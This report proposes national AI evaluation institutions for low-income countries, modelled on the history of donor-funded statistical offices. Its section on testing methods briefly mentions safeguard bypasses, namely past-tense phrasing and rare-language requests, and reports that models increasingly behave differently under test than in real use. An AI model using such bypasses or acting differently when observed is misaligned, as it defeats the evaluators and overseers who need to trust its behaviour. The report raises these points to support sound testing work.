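# Building lasting national AI evaluation institutions in countries that start from nothing: lessons from statistical offices

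## What an AI evaluation institution does, and why to compare it with a statistical office

AI evaluation means testing an AI model, or a system already in use, to learn what it can do, how it fails and what harm it may cause. An AI evaluation institution does this work with permanent staff and a public mandate that lasts longer than a single project. Britain, the United States and a small number of other mostly rich countries have set up such institutions since 2023. Most countries have none, although their hospitals, banks and ministries increasingly use AI from abroad.

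A national statistical office is the public body that produces a country's official statistics, such as the census, the price index and household surveys. Many poor countries built theirs within living memory, usually with foreign money, foreign methods and very few trained staff. A poor country that wants to test AI today is in roughly the same position. Some of those offices became permanent, and others declined when the foreign-funded projects ended. The oldest public AI testing bodies are about three years old, too young to show what makes one last, so anyone planning a new one needs evidence from older institutions such as statistical offices, whose history covers decades.

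### How people test AI

A model is a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. A system is the model plus the software around it, such as a chat window. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways of analysing the risks of models and systems. A new testing body would mostly rely on benchmarks, red-teaming and tests of systems in use.

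A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tester sends each task to the model, records the answer, marks it against a reference answer (or has a person or another model mark it) and averages the marks. Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions in Kiswahili, and the chatbot gets 160 of 200 test questions right. Its score is 80%. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1−p)/n), here √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. That margin holds only if the 200 questions are a random draw from what patients will ask, and they seldom are. Survey statisticians see the same problem when a household survey samples only the capital, because the margin of error is small but the national estimate is wrong.

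Benchmarks have other weaknesses. Models can get multiple-choice questions right through shortcuts, and a test no longer separates models once most of them score near the top. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. The warm versions made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, but their benchmark scores were similar.

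Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a model's failures. People or an automated system try inputs that might produce something harmful, and adjust them as they learn what works. Researchers have bypassed safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense, or by writing it in a language that is rare in the training data. The second method matters a great deal to a country whose languages are rare online, because testers who work in English will not come across it. Results depend on who the attackers are, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use, so a team that finds no failures has not shown that the model has none.

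Neither method shows what happens once nurses, clerks and patients use a system. Field-testing does, by measuring the system in its working environment. In one medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. An audit is narrower, in that outsiders examine one system and document their findings.

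Test results also go out of date. Developers update their models, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. A country that wants to know whether its chatbot is safe therefore needs more than a one-off project. It has to keep testing, much as it has to keep collecting prices to know its inflation rate.

### What a standing institution needs

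*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluation requires freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so. An institution can have one of these without the others. An evaluation institution needs staff, computing power, access to models, money, a legal mandate and the right to publish. It also needs test questions and software, but its staff can write the questions, and some of the software is free.

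The British AI Security Institute is an example of a well-resourced evaluation body. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Companies let it test leading models before release. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

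Even rich governments struggle to hire. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for policy and legal officers at the EU's AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, against roughly $199,000 to $290,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. LawAI (2026) cites an extreme case in which Meta reportedly offered one researcher €190 million, more than the whole annual budget of the American, British or EU oversight body. A ministry in a low-income country competes for the same people but can offer them far less. The likely result is brain drain, in which trained staff leave for better-paid work abroad or with donors and firms at home.

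Computing needs vary more than the British figures suggest. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to study how speech recognition improves with more data. A new institution could afford studies of that size. Testing the most capable models as agents over many long attempts costs much more.

Access to models is harder to secure, because testers cannot buy or build it themselves. With most commercial models, an outsider can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the internals, which rules out some kinds of test. Access can also be withdrawn. In June 2026 the US government required licences before Anthropic could release its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not sort foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July. Researchers at the University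 of Surrey cite this episode to argue for access guarantees between governments. Testers who have the computers to run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for download, can avoid this problem by using them.

How long funding lasts matters as much as the amount. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects, and all of them relied on temporary resources, such as a research grant, free credits from a cloud company or a place in an exercise that others organised.

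A legal mandate determines what the body may test, whom it can require to cooperate and who can change its task. Britain's institute is well funded, but its mandate is weak. Its access depends on company goodwill, and its mandate changed twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, has called for a regulator that can compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister defends the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law.

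The right to publish is the cheapest item on the list and may be the easiest to lose. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American counterpart, a centre with $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think closeness to the president could bring the centre money and standing, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings.

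### What a statistical office does, and the UN principles

A statistical office collects, processes and publishes figures on a regular schedule. In most countries it is the main producer of official statistics, but its share ranges from under 40% to almost 100%, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems*. Ministries and the central bank supply the rest. The handbook recommends that parliament write the office's professional independence into the statistics law, because a government can change lower-level rules on its own. The law should also set the rules for appointing and dismissing the chief statistician. Statisticians should control their methods, their definitions and the timing and content of each release, and they should have no part in decisions about individual people or firms.

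Behind this advice stand ten principles, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in January 2014. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) come, in shortened form, to this:

1. Official statistics serve the government, the economy and the public alike, and agencies make them available impartially.
2. Agencies choose their methods on strictly professional grounds.
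3. They explain their sources and methods along with the figures.
4. They may comment when someone misreads or misuses the figures.
5. They may use surveys or administrative records, and they weigh quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents.
6. Data on individual people and firms stay confidential and serve only statistical purposes.
7. The laws and rules of the statistical system are public.
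8. Agencies within a country coordinate with one another.
9. They use international concepts, classifications and methods.
10. Countries cooperate to improve official statistics everywhere.

A General Assembly resolution is not binding, as is implicit in the preamble's statement that the principles need legal and institutional guarantees and respect "at all political levels". The second and ninth principles are in some tension, because an office that adopts the international classification gains figures that others can compare and trust but gives up a little of its own judgement about what to count. If foreign experts write the classification, the questionnaire and the software, the office falls into methodological dependence, relying on others to decide what it measures, how it scores and which tools it uses.

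AI evaluation has no equivalent text for institutions. The closest standard that Adan and colleagues found, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, resources, analytic freedom and openness about methods. It applies to individual evaluations and does not cover the evaluators' job security.

### Starting from nothing, and lasting

Even a country that starts from nothing usually has a computer science department, a few researchers with cloud credits and a data protection office. It lacks a permanent team with the duty to test AI, the right to demand access and a budget that outlives the current grant. Few audits of AI systems have been published in such countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast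 Asia. It found no fully published audits in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Latin American governments, by comparison, have at least 234 documented algorithms in public use or development.

Those numbers should be read with caution, because the two work with Eticas, which carries out audits and would gain from more demand for them, and because their count leaves out unpublished reports held by ministries, including two of their own. But even if they missed half the cases, the total would still be tiny. Their explanation for the gap is more open to dispute. They think the main problem is funding, and that skills will follow once somebody pays for audits and requires them. Adan and colleagues think that more resources on the present terms would leave outsiders deciding what to test and on whose machines. Statistical offices can help us judge between these views, because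 many of them did receive the money.

An institution counts as durable if it is still choosing, running and publishing its own measurements after its first donors have left and the government has changed. A donor here is a foreign government, development bank or foundation that pays for an institution's work. An office that still issues a survey every five years fails this test if the questionnaire comes from abroad, because the office isn't choosing what it measures. A body that has only worked under the ministers who founded it has not yet faced the test. The American centre never had foreign donors, but it did go through a change of government, and by November 2026 it was failing the publication part of the test.

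### Why the comparison is worth making

Statistical offices and AI evaluation institutions both produce measurements that powerful people may dislike. An inflation figure can embarrass a finance minister, and a test of a welfare algorithm can embarrass the ministry that bought it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk and found that in practice it detected poverty. They delivered the report in March 2020, and it remains unreleased. They do not say why, so this may be neglect rather than suppression, though the effect on the public is the same.

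Both also need people with quantitative training, who are scarce and can earn more elsewhere. In poor countries, outsiders often pay for the work and want results that fit their own purposes. For a statistical office, this usually means figures donors can compare across countries. Something similar has already happened in AI. For thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia with GIZ, the German development agency, Galdon Clavell and Magaard adapted their method to the agency's programme and did not use their full audit protocol.

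Finally, both kinds of institution can borrow methods. A young statistical office takes its classifications from the UN, and a young AI tester can download Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, or translate an English benchmark. Masakhane, an African research community, translated one for its Uhura safety benchmark. Borrowing saves years of work, but the borrowed questions may not matter locally. The comparison has limits, since a statistical office measures its own country's population and an AI tester often measures a foreign company's product.

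### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence on statistical offices is of several kinds, all partial. Evaluations of aid programmes show what the money bought, but they tend to end at about the same time as the funding, and the donor has often commissioned them. Comparisons of offices with similar beginnings can suggest why one grew, but with only a handful of cases, many explanations fit. Cross-country scores cover far more ground and reveal broad patterns, but they give credit for what is easy to check, such as a law on paper, and miss informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister. Staff surveys record pay, training and plans to leave, but mostly miss people who have already left. Histories cover a long enough period to show who really made the decisions, but cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

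The evidence on AI is newer. Studies of published reports can establish who received credit for which task, but not why. Adan and colleagues, for example, could see that Canada ran no models in three international testing exercises, but could not tell whether that was its own choice. An audit shows in detail how one system fails but reveals very little about systems nobody has examined. Founding documents (the laws, decrees and budgets that create a new body) show what a government promised, but not whether it delivered.

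## Evaluations of foreign aid to statistical offices

In 2005 more than 100 donors and developing countries agreed to the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness. Recipient countries would lead their own plans, and donors would work through those countries' institutions and harmonise procedures with one another. Both sides would manage by results and be accountable for how they used the money. Judging results requires statistics, so the British and Swedish aid agencies, DFID and Sida, paid for a separate study of aid to statistics as part of the declaration's evaluation.

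DFID's *Thematic Study of Support to Statistical Capacity Building* (2009) covers 1992 to 2008. In early 2008, consultants from Oxford Policy Management interviewed statisticians, officials and donors in Cambodia, Niger and Zambia. They studied Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Liberia, Rwanda and Tanzania mainly from documents, and also examined the records of DFID and Sida as donors.

Donors had mostly ignored the declaration's principles when they paid for statistics. Bangladesh had three donors in the field, Liberia seven, and the other countries roughly ten to fourteen each. Donors to health or education often worked from a joint strategy, but no country in the study treated statistics as a separate sector, so its donors had no regular occasion to agree on who would pay for what.

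### Eight conditions for capacity

The consultants started from the reforms that most interviewees considered successful, above all those in Niger and Tanzania. They asked what these had in common and what the disappointing cases lacked, and they arrived at eight conditions:

1. Leaders at the top of government want results. In Niger the push came from alarm over a low score on the UN's Human Development Index.
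2. The office answers to its own government, through a board or council that really meets. One council in the Gambia seems never to have done so.
3. The rules allow reform. In Zambia the parent ministry controlled recruitment and promotion, and it moved slowly.
4. The office has a realistic strategy and work programme. Burkina Faso's strategy had five components and no order of priority.
5. Money is predictable and matches what the staff can handle.
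6. Managers are competent. Before its reforms, Niger's office performed badly even with trained staff and resources.
7. The office has enough trained staff, which Liberia did not after its war.
8. Methods and tools suit the country. A way of measuring yields on flat fields with one crop fails on hillsides where farmers mix several.

The study's formula for this is q = f, g, i, s, r, m, t, a, where q is statistical capacity and each other letter stands for one condition, in the order above. It uses commas because the consultants could not say how the conditions combine. They held that all eight are necessary, that none is enough alone, and that the first ones matter most. If so, the weakest condition limits capacity, and a donor who doubles the budget of an office with no qualified statisticians will get very little for the money.

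Most aid went to training and survey technique. DFID's consultants cite a European Commission review of some 30 EU-funded projects, of which only one supported management and none dealt with how the statistical system worked within the wider government. Providers and recipients are both more comfortable with technical help than with advice on management. Statistics Sweden worked with Vietnam's statistical office for ten years but did not advise on management until it had built up trust, when the project was nearly over.

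The consultants say that most of the eight conditions would suit a tax office equally well. They name three features that set statistics apart: trained people are scarcer than in most public services, foreign users also want the statistics, and governments give statistics low priority. An AI evaluation institution would share the first two. It might escape the third, because politicians talk about AI far more than about national accounts, but ministers who like talking about AI may not want it tested.

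### How donor money sets priorities

The consultants described how offices chose their work as "what gets funded gets done", and added that this often reflected the funders' priorities more than the government's. This began with how governments and donors divided the costs, and no donor had to order it.

Governments usually paid for the building, the salaries and a few cheap routine series. Donors paid the field costs of large surveys. An office could therefore have statisticians on its payroll but no money for fieldwork until a donor wanted a survey.

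Donors mostly wanted social surveys, because they had to report to their taxpayers and track the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2015 on matters such as poverty and child mortality. This required national figures they could compare between countries. Household surveys supply these fairly quickly, whereas records from clinics and schools were often too poor to use.

Statistical offices had their own reasons to agree to surveys, which brought new equipment and daily allowances for staff on very low pay. Managers therefore accepted more surveys than their staff could do well. Rwanda carried out eleven in ten years, and in Niger, surveys and censuses took 73% of the budget.

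Staff then spent their time on the work that donors funded. Routine records can show what is happening in a single district, which a national survey can't, but when ministries needed help repairing these records, the statisticians were often busy with a donor's survey. Economic statistics also became outdated. Zambia spent years looking for a donor to fund an economic census, even though the International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly called better economic statistics a high priority there. Niger could not find a donor for the household budget survey it needed to modernise its economic figures. In Cambodia, the Asian Development Bank cut its funding for economic statistics. Across 22 countries that the IMF assessed, 91% of the systems for producing national accounts lacked adequate resources.

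Finally, the office came to answer to its donors. Each project had its own accounts and reports, so the national board had little left to supervise. The donors could not supervise the office either, because their only real sanction was to withdraw. DFID's consultants expected that another donor who wanted the data would then step in. When the consultants asked donors in one of the weaker countries about taking a joint position with the office to improve its work, several were uncomfortable with anything that might interrupt their flow of data.

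Late payments from donors made matters worse. Fieldwork depends on the seasons, so a late payment can delay a survey badly, and the results then come too late for ministers to use when they revise their plans. Donors complained about the late results but rarely connected them with their own late payments.

The consumer price index avoided these problems. Every African country in an IMF programme on data publication met the recommended timetable for the index, while only 14% met the timetable for population data. Governments need the index to manage the money supply, and chief statisticians told the consultants that ministers held them strongly accountable for it. It is also cheap to produce, and governments pay for most of it themselves. A new AI evaluation institution would benefit from a similar product, perhaps a yearly test of the system that allocates welfare payments, timed so that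 the finance minister has the result before the budget.

Donors may have pushed local priorities aside, or they may have filled a gap that governments had left. Official statistics cost little. In a few Asian countries they took up about 0.2% of government spending with aid included, so a government that cared about its national accounts could probably have paid for better ones. Donor surveys were also useful to the countries surveyed. Early ones in Uganda showed more rural poverty than expected, and in Vietnam they showed that mountain minorities were missing out on rising living standards.

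The evidence on the other side comes from what governments did with money they could spend freely. Zambia could not find a donor for its economic census and seems to have paid for it itself with the help of budget support, which is aid paid straight into the government's budget. The census looks like a real priority that donor money had crowded out. But the consultants call the evidence for this pattern weak, and government funding for statistics tended to fall back to basic costs the year after. Governments probably did have priorities of their own, but rarely held them strongly enough to keep paying for them.

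### Common funds and predictable money

A common fund pools money from several donors, within the country, to support a single national plan. Tanzania's fund paid for a poverty-monitoring plan that the government had tied to its main development strategy. The plan limited what donors could ask for and protected a core of routine work. A lead donor with a statistician in the country helped the other donors present a common position. Even so, only six of the fourteen donors in Tanzania were fully coordinated.

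Rwanda's fund is the better documented of the two. *Statistics for Results Facility* (Ngo and Flatt 2014), written for the World Bank, describes its yearly cycle. In January, a committee chaired by a senior finance ministry official discussed the statistical office's draft plan and budget for the coming year, and donors said roughly how much they could give. The government aimed to approve the plan by March, in time for the national budget. Donors then paid into a single account at the central bank, the committee checked progress every quarter, and in October it discussed an independent review of the previous year. DFID and the European Commission paid in first, and the World Bank joined in 2012. Other donors, including several UN agencies, kept their money separate but worked within the same plan.

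Pooling donors' money helped when the World Bank held up its payment into the fund. The Bank had found that $5.5 million of spending on preparations for the population census had not followed its procedures. The other donors were flexible, so the census went ahead.

In both Tanzania and Rwanda, the model had the weakness that the donors' committee became a second authority beside the statistical office's own board. Tanzania's board may have become less active, since its last publicly available report dated from 2004. To avoid this problem in Burkina Faso, the European Commission planned to give its money to the governing body of the statistical system instead of the office.

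Funds run from abroad did worse, at least when applications were rejected. Zambia applied to one such fund, but the World Bank's country office rejected the application, and nobody told Zambia's statisticians or the fund's managers.

Money did little without the other conditions. One country in the DFID study took out a World Bank loan for building statistical capacity (Statcap). Its statistical office had more resources, but by 2008 the quality of its output had not yet improved, and one donor complained about weak accountability. Donors then planned to send their next round of support through the governing body.

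The World Bank tried to act on lessons of this kind. In 2009, with British and Dutch money, it launched the Statistics for Results Facility, a grant scheme based on the Paris principles. Each country needed a national statistical strategy, and donors were to align their support with it. The bank also hoped that its grants would attract money from others. Most of the eight grants were about $10 million each. The largest, to Afghanistan, was $14 million, and the smallest, to Senegal, was $2.2 million.

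Ngo and Flatt reviewed the scheme in 2013, when only Afghanistan, Nigeria and Rwanda had projects well under way. They surveyed officials, donors and data users in all eight countries and received 110 replies (a 36% response rate). In the three active countries, 72% of respondents thought the grants had been at least somewhat successful in attracting extra money. But only 10% of respondents directly credited the grants with any rise in their government's own spending, and about as many said the rise would have happened anyway. Among local donors, 7% said the grants had led them to give more. In Rwanda, the strongest case, the government's contribution stayed at about 3.2 billion Rwandan francs from one financial year to the next.

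Rwanda's office was not yet independent in other ways. It relied heavily on foreign consultants, many of its own staff had joined within the past two years, and some interviewees worried that these new staff were getting too little practical training. Ministries praised its work, but some of its data were still late. If the donors had left in 2013, it is hard to see who would have done the more specialised work.

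Data users knew little about the grant scheme. Recipients had to survey their users' satisfaction, but in countries that had already done so, more than three-quarters of respondents from the main user groups either didn't know about the survey or got the facts about it wrong.

### When the money ends

*Data and Evidence*, a 2017 report by the World Bank's own evaluation office, found that data quality worsened in some countries when support ended from the bank's trust funds, which hold donors' money for a set purpose. It also found significant successes where the bank had supported a whole national system and not just single surveys. The bank had been less effective at getting governments to use data in their decisions and at improving the records that ministries keep. By its own account, the bank commits about $90 million a year to data and statistical capacity, which is a large sum for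 poorly funded statistical offices but modest compared with its other lending.

DFID's consultants had seen the same pattern in Tanzania and Laos. In both countries, long partnerships with an established foreign statistical office, known as twinning, brought technical gains, but the governments did not match these gains with funding. After a project ended, staff skills tended to last better than the budget did, provided the staff stayed.

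The latest and largest case is the Demographic and Health Surveys, a set of household surveys that measure births, child deaths, nutrition and disease. The US government had funded them in more than 90 countries since 1984 but cut off the money in February 2025.

The DFID study shows why some statistical offices were badly placed for this. In 2008 its consultants heard that the surveys were timely, useful and of high quality, but statisticians also told them that the programme was an especially unsatisfactory arrangement because foreign specialists did the analysis outside the country. Local staff learned to collect and enter the data but learned much less about analysing it. In Tanzania and Cambodia, some people said the health sector had been slow to improve its own records because it could rely on the American-funded surveys. If that is right, the countries that relied most on the surveys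 have the weakest alternatives.

The consultants' expectation that another donor would step in also fits this case badly. It makes sense when one donor out of ten leaves one country, but here the programme's main funder withdrew from every country at once. Any replacement would have had to take on the whole programme or choose between countries. AI testers who depend on free credits from a single cloud company, as some African projects have done, run the same risk on a smaller scale.

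Meanwhile the demand for figures had grown. When the United Nations evaluated its own support for national statistics in 2016, its statisticians had drawn up more than 300 indicators to track the 169 targets of the Sustainable Development Goals, which had replaced the Millennium Development Goals in 2015. More than 30 UN bodies had a mandate to support national statistical systems. Each may have had good reasons for its requests, but a small office that deals with even a few of these bodies will spend much of its time responding to them.

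### What these evaluations cannot show

All these findings rest on very few cases. DFID's consultants chose countries partly because they were willing to take part, and they admit that they could not rigorously select cases of success and failure. They also tested their eight conditions on the same countries from which they had derived them. The successful countries tended to have several advantages at once, and the consultants say they could not separate the causes. Rwanda, Niger and Tanzania all raised statisticians' pay and their statistical offices improved, but each also had better management or a government more interested in results.

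None of the studies had a proper comparison group, such as similar offices that applied for a grant and just missed out. The World Bank instead invited countries into its facility, a choice Ngo and Flatt describe as a compromise between analytical and political considerations. Simple comparisons can also understate what aid achieved. After 1999 the World Bank's score for statistical capacity rose by 24% worldwide but only 14% in Africa, which had received a relatively large amount of technical assistance. The assistance may have failed, or donors may simply have sent it where offices were weakest. The score was also doubtful, since in Cambodia and Niger it bore little relation to the changes that people working with the statistics had noticed.

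Donors also paid for most of this work, and often for studies of themselves. DFID and Sida funded a study that examined the two of them as donors. Oxford Policy Management carried it out, and Rwanda's statistical office was relying on the same firm's consultants in 2013. A group of evaluators from UN agencies managed the UN's evaluation, and some of them had already assessed the same work for their own agencies. They brought expertise, but they were judging a system they belonged to.

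This doesn't seem to have made the evaluations flattering. The DFID study contains quite strong criticism of donors, and the World Bank's evaluators reported that data had got worse after the bank's money ended. The funders' influence shows more in the questions. DFID asked which donor approaches to building capacity worked best, so the consultants never had to consider whether an office might have done better with fewer donors or none. In the World Bank's survey, Ngo and Flatt noticed that the people with the largest stake in the grants, such as project managers and statistical offices, were generally more positive than the users of statistics. In Ghana, 80% of respondents thought the scheme had helped or could help officials base decisions on data, although parliament had not yet approved the country's grant. In Afghanistan, where the project had been running since 2011, 11% thought so.

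The timing of these evaluations is the most serious obstacle to learning from them what makes an institution last. The consultants judged Tanzania a success in 2008, while donors were still paying into its fund, and Rwanda's fund was at its height in 2013. Neither statistical office had yet had to operate without that money.

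## Case comparisons of statistical offices that grew and offices that stayed weak

Country histories can cover a statistical office through debt crises, dictatorships and changes of government, long after any single aid project has closed. In *Who wants to know?*, Dargent, Lotta and colleagues (2018) compared ten Latin American countries to find out why some statistical offices had become strong while others, in fairly similar societies, had stayed weak. They did the study for the Inter-American Development Bank, a lender that supports these offices.

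A government has reasons to underfund its statisticians. Taylor (2016), in *The Political Economy of Statistical Capacity*, points out that the figures governments need for planning also help citizens hold ministers to account. Dargent and colleagues add that many governments have nothing particular to hide but give statistics low priority.

### How the ten offices scored

The bank's researchers built an index from 89 indicators, divided about equally among four dimensions: resources, rules (which include the office's independence and its power to coordinate other producers of statistics), methods, and publication. They scored most indicators by choosing one of four descriptions, worth 10 (the ideal case), 6.7, 3.3 or 0 points. Each dimension's score is the simple average of its indicators, and the overall score is the average of the four dimensions. Mexico's overall score is (8.25 + 9.17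 + 9.36 + 8.54) / 4 = 8.83. The information dates from 2015 and 2016.

| Country | Resources | Rules | Methods | Publication | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 8.25 | 9.17 | 9.36 | 8.54 | 8.83 |
| Colombia | 8.33 | 7.07 | 9.85 | 7.52 | 8.19 |
| Brazil | 8.02 | 6.78 | 8.78 | 7.75 | 7.83 |
| Peru | 6.85 | 7.26 | 7.19 | 7.61 | 7.23 |
| Ecuador | 6.91 | 6.78 | 7.31 | 6.77 | 6.94 |
| Dominican Republic | 7.35 | 5.00 | 7.52 | 4.83 | 6.18 |
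| Argentina | 6.00 | 4.40 | 6.00 | 7.40 | 5.95 |
| Bolivia | 5.81 | 5.56 | 5.78 | 5.87 | 5.76 |
| El Salvador | 6.26 | 5.19 | 5.55 | 4.53 | 5.38 |
| Guatemala | 5.67 | 3.46 | 3.93 | 4.85 | 4.48 |

The offices differ less in their scores for resources, which run from 5.67 to 8.33, than in their scores for rules, which run from 3.46 to 9.17. The Dominican Republic ranks fourth on resources and second from last on publication. Its managers had attracted foreign grants and qualified staff since 2004, but they worked under a 1959 law that gave the office neither independence nor authority over other producers of statistics.

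Small gaps in the ranking mean little, because each office's own staff supplied most of the information. Colombia's score may be somewhat high because the researchers arrived just after a reform. Argentina's may be somewhat low because its office had only just emerged from years of political interference in its price index.

The scores also closely follow the general quality of each country's civil service. But Colombia, Peru, Ecuador and Mexico had noticeably better statistical offices than their civil services would predict, so an office can get ahead of the state around it. Dargent and colleagues put this down to five factors:

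1. Ministries and other agencies with strong technical staff need good data for their own work.
2. Foreign obligations, money and training push a government to improve its figures.
3. The president takes an interest in the office.
4. An economic or political crisis opens the way to reform.
5. Businesses, researchers, journalists and campaign groups use the figures and complain when they get worse.

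The first four factors can also hold an office back, so a planner who knows only that a country has, say, an interested president can't predict much. The histories give a better idea of when each factor helps.

### Mexico

Mexico founded its statistics and geography institute, INEGI, in 1983, during a severe financial crisis. The new government needed to convince foreign lenders that its figures were reliable, and many of its senior officials were economists used to working with statistics. INEGI's first president later became finance minister, which suggests how seriously the government took the job.

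After the 1985 earthquake, the government moved INEGI from Mexico City to Aguascalientes. Other federal jobs were scarce there, so trained staff tended to stay, and ministers were further away. The move also left INEGI somewhat isolated from new people and ideas.

A second financial crisis came at the end of 1994. Until then, the Bank of Mexico had published figures on its foreign reserves only irregularly. The IMF called for new publication standards so that outsiders could spot trouble earlier, and the bank adopted them wholeheartedly to repair its reputation. Meanwhile, INEGI was one of the first offices in the world to adopt new international recommendations on national accounts.

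INEGI was still part of the finance ministry in 2000, when an opposition party won power for the first time in more than 70 years. The party had campaigned for an independent INEGI but became less enthusiastic in office. The new opposition then introduced its own bills. The government had no majority in Congress and might well lose the next election. Independence would keep INEGI out of its rivals' control if they won, and the government preferred to set the terms of the reform itself. In 2006 it secured a constitutional amendment that made INEGI autonomous.

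Congress had 180 days to pass a law with the details and took two years. The finance ministry resisted until the law placed INEGI's budget under the ministry's spending ceilings, a limit that Mexico's other autonomous bodies do not face. The Bank of Mexico won limits on INEGI's authority over other producers of statistics. Dargent and colleagues think INEGI's independence is probably unique in the world, even in this weakened form.

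Mexican politicians gave up control of the figures when it benefited them, first by winning the confidence of lenders and later by protecting them from their rivals. INEGI had 23 years to build up its staff and methods before it became independent, and Dargent and colleagues argue that offices often win better laws because they already have some power. If a country starts an AI evaluation institution with a model statute, that statute may therefore have few defenders in its early years.

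Party competition does not always help. El Salvador's two main parties each drafted a law to strengthen the statistical office while in government, and each refused to support the other's draft when in opposition. The office was still working under a 1955 law, and its salaries were below the public-sector minimum for each grade. El Salvador had few capable agencies that needed good data, so its parties probably lost little by blocking each other. Mexico, by contrast, had already seen autonomy work at its central bank and electoral institute. In Guatemala, parties came and went too quickly to pursue any long reform, and at the time of the study the country's last census dated from 2002.

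### Peru

Peru's institute, now called INEI, dates from 1975, when a reforming military government wanted figures for its development plans. In the 1980s it took over the national accounts by agreement with the central bank and ran several surveys new to the country, largely with foreign money. Then the economy collapsed. President Alan García decided not to pay the foreign debt, and much of the foreign help stopped. During the hyperinflation that followed, the public had little trust in the institute, and other agencies began to produce price data. In 1990 an austerity programme closed the statistical offices inside the ministries.

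Mexico and Peru both went through debt crises in the 1980s, with opposite results for their statisticians. A likely reason is that Mexico's government was trying to win back lenders who cared about the figures, while García's government in Peru had fallen out with its lenders and had much less to gain from better figures.

In 2000 the authoritarian government of Alberto Fujimori fell amid corruption scandals, and INEI had to rebuild its credibility. Its managers had the inherited economic and social figures audited, published updated versions, and put the underlying databases online for free. Civil servants who had treated the data as the institute's property had to treat them as public. Visits to the website rose from 300,000 in 2001 to more than 2 million in 2008, though some of that increase must reflect the spread of the internet.

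INEI gained defenders by making its data open. Researchers and organisations came to rely on its figures, and a commission of outside poverty experts reviewed its methods and results. Critics can easily call poverty rates politically biased, and the commission's members could vouch for INEI's.

Career statisticians from INEI's own staff also led the institute for the ten years before the study. Formal and informal rules kept the technical teams in place through changes of government. This protected the methods from politicians but made the institute slow to try anything new.

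Because INEI's pay was low, young professionals left for other parts of the state or for private firms, and the institute could not attract people with stronger qualifications. It also had little political weight, and its leaders couldn't negotiate with ministers as equals or get other producers of statistics to follow their lead. A 2008 reform required it to have a board of directors, but no board was operating when Dargent studied it. The 2017 census exposed these weaknesses, as INEI struggled to run it efficiently and to gain the public's trust.

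INEI had nevertheless survived hyperinflation and an authoritarian government, and most of the people Dargent interviewed thought well of it. Dargent was less sure about its future, because its autonomy seemed to depend partly on a stable economy and on parties too weak to interfere.

### Colombia and obligations from abroad

Colombia's statistical department, DANE, was one of the region's best long before its legal position improved. The president could dismiss its director at any time, and three directors resigned within a decade over disagreements with the government. But an informal rule protected DANE. Presidents generally appointed respected experts to the finance ministry, the planning department and the central bank, and did much the same at DANE, which supplied these agencies with data.

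Attempts to improve the law failed for years. Most users thought DANE worked well enough, presidents preferred to keep control, and the central bank did not want DANE to coordinate its statistics. Colombia was trying to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards for its members. In January 2015 the OECD's secretariat recommended a law to confirm DANE's professional independence and coordinating role. DANE's managers used the recommendation to revive a failed proposal. They won over the planning department, overcame the central bank's resistance, and had the text included in the national development plan to improve its chances in Congress. It became law that June.

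The reform gave DANE authority to coordinate and regulate the statistical system, but the president could still replace the director. Foreign pressure had overcome a rival agency's resistance but had not reduced the president's power.

It worked because the government badly wanted something that only membership could give. Loan conditions were less effective. Dargent and colleagues found little sign that lenders used the austerity programmes of the 1990s to improve statistics outside Mexico, and in Peru lenders let the government cut the statistical offices' budgets. Bolivia improved its social data when donors tied debt relief to poverty targets, but that kind of demand can fade once the relief has arrived. To protect AI testing in the same way, a country would need an agreement with benefits that its finance minister would not want to lose.

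### How published data and demanding users protect an office

A law can forbid interference, but somebody has to notice it and object. When an office announces its release dates in advance, outsiders can see a delay. When it also publishes its methods and databases, an economist can recalculate a result and ask why it has changed. People who use the figures lose something when the figures are wrong, so they have a motive to complain, and a minister who pressures the office has to expect their objections.

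In 1994 Bolivia gave municipalities a stake in the census by passing legislation that tied the money they receive to their population. It also required a census every ten years. The previous two had come after gaps of 26 and 16 years. After the 2012 census, the central government announced preliminary results before the statisticians had finished checking them. The figures later changed, and the regions that lost out protested. The protests came too late to prevent the interference, but the government could not hide it.

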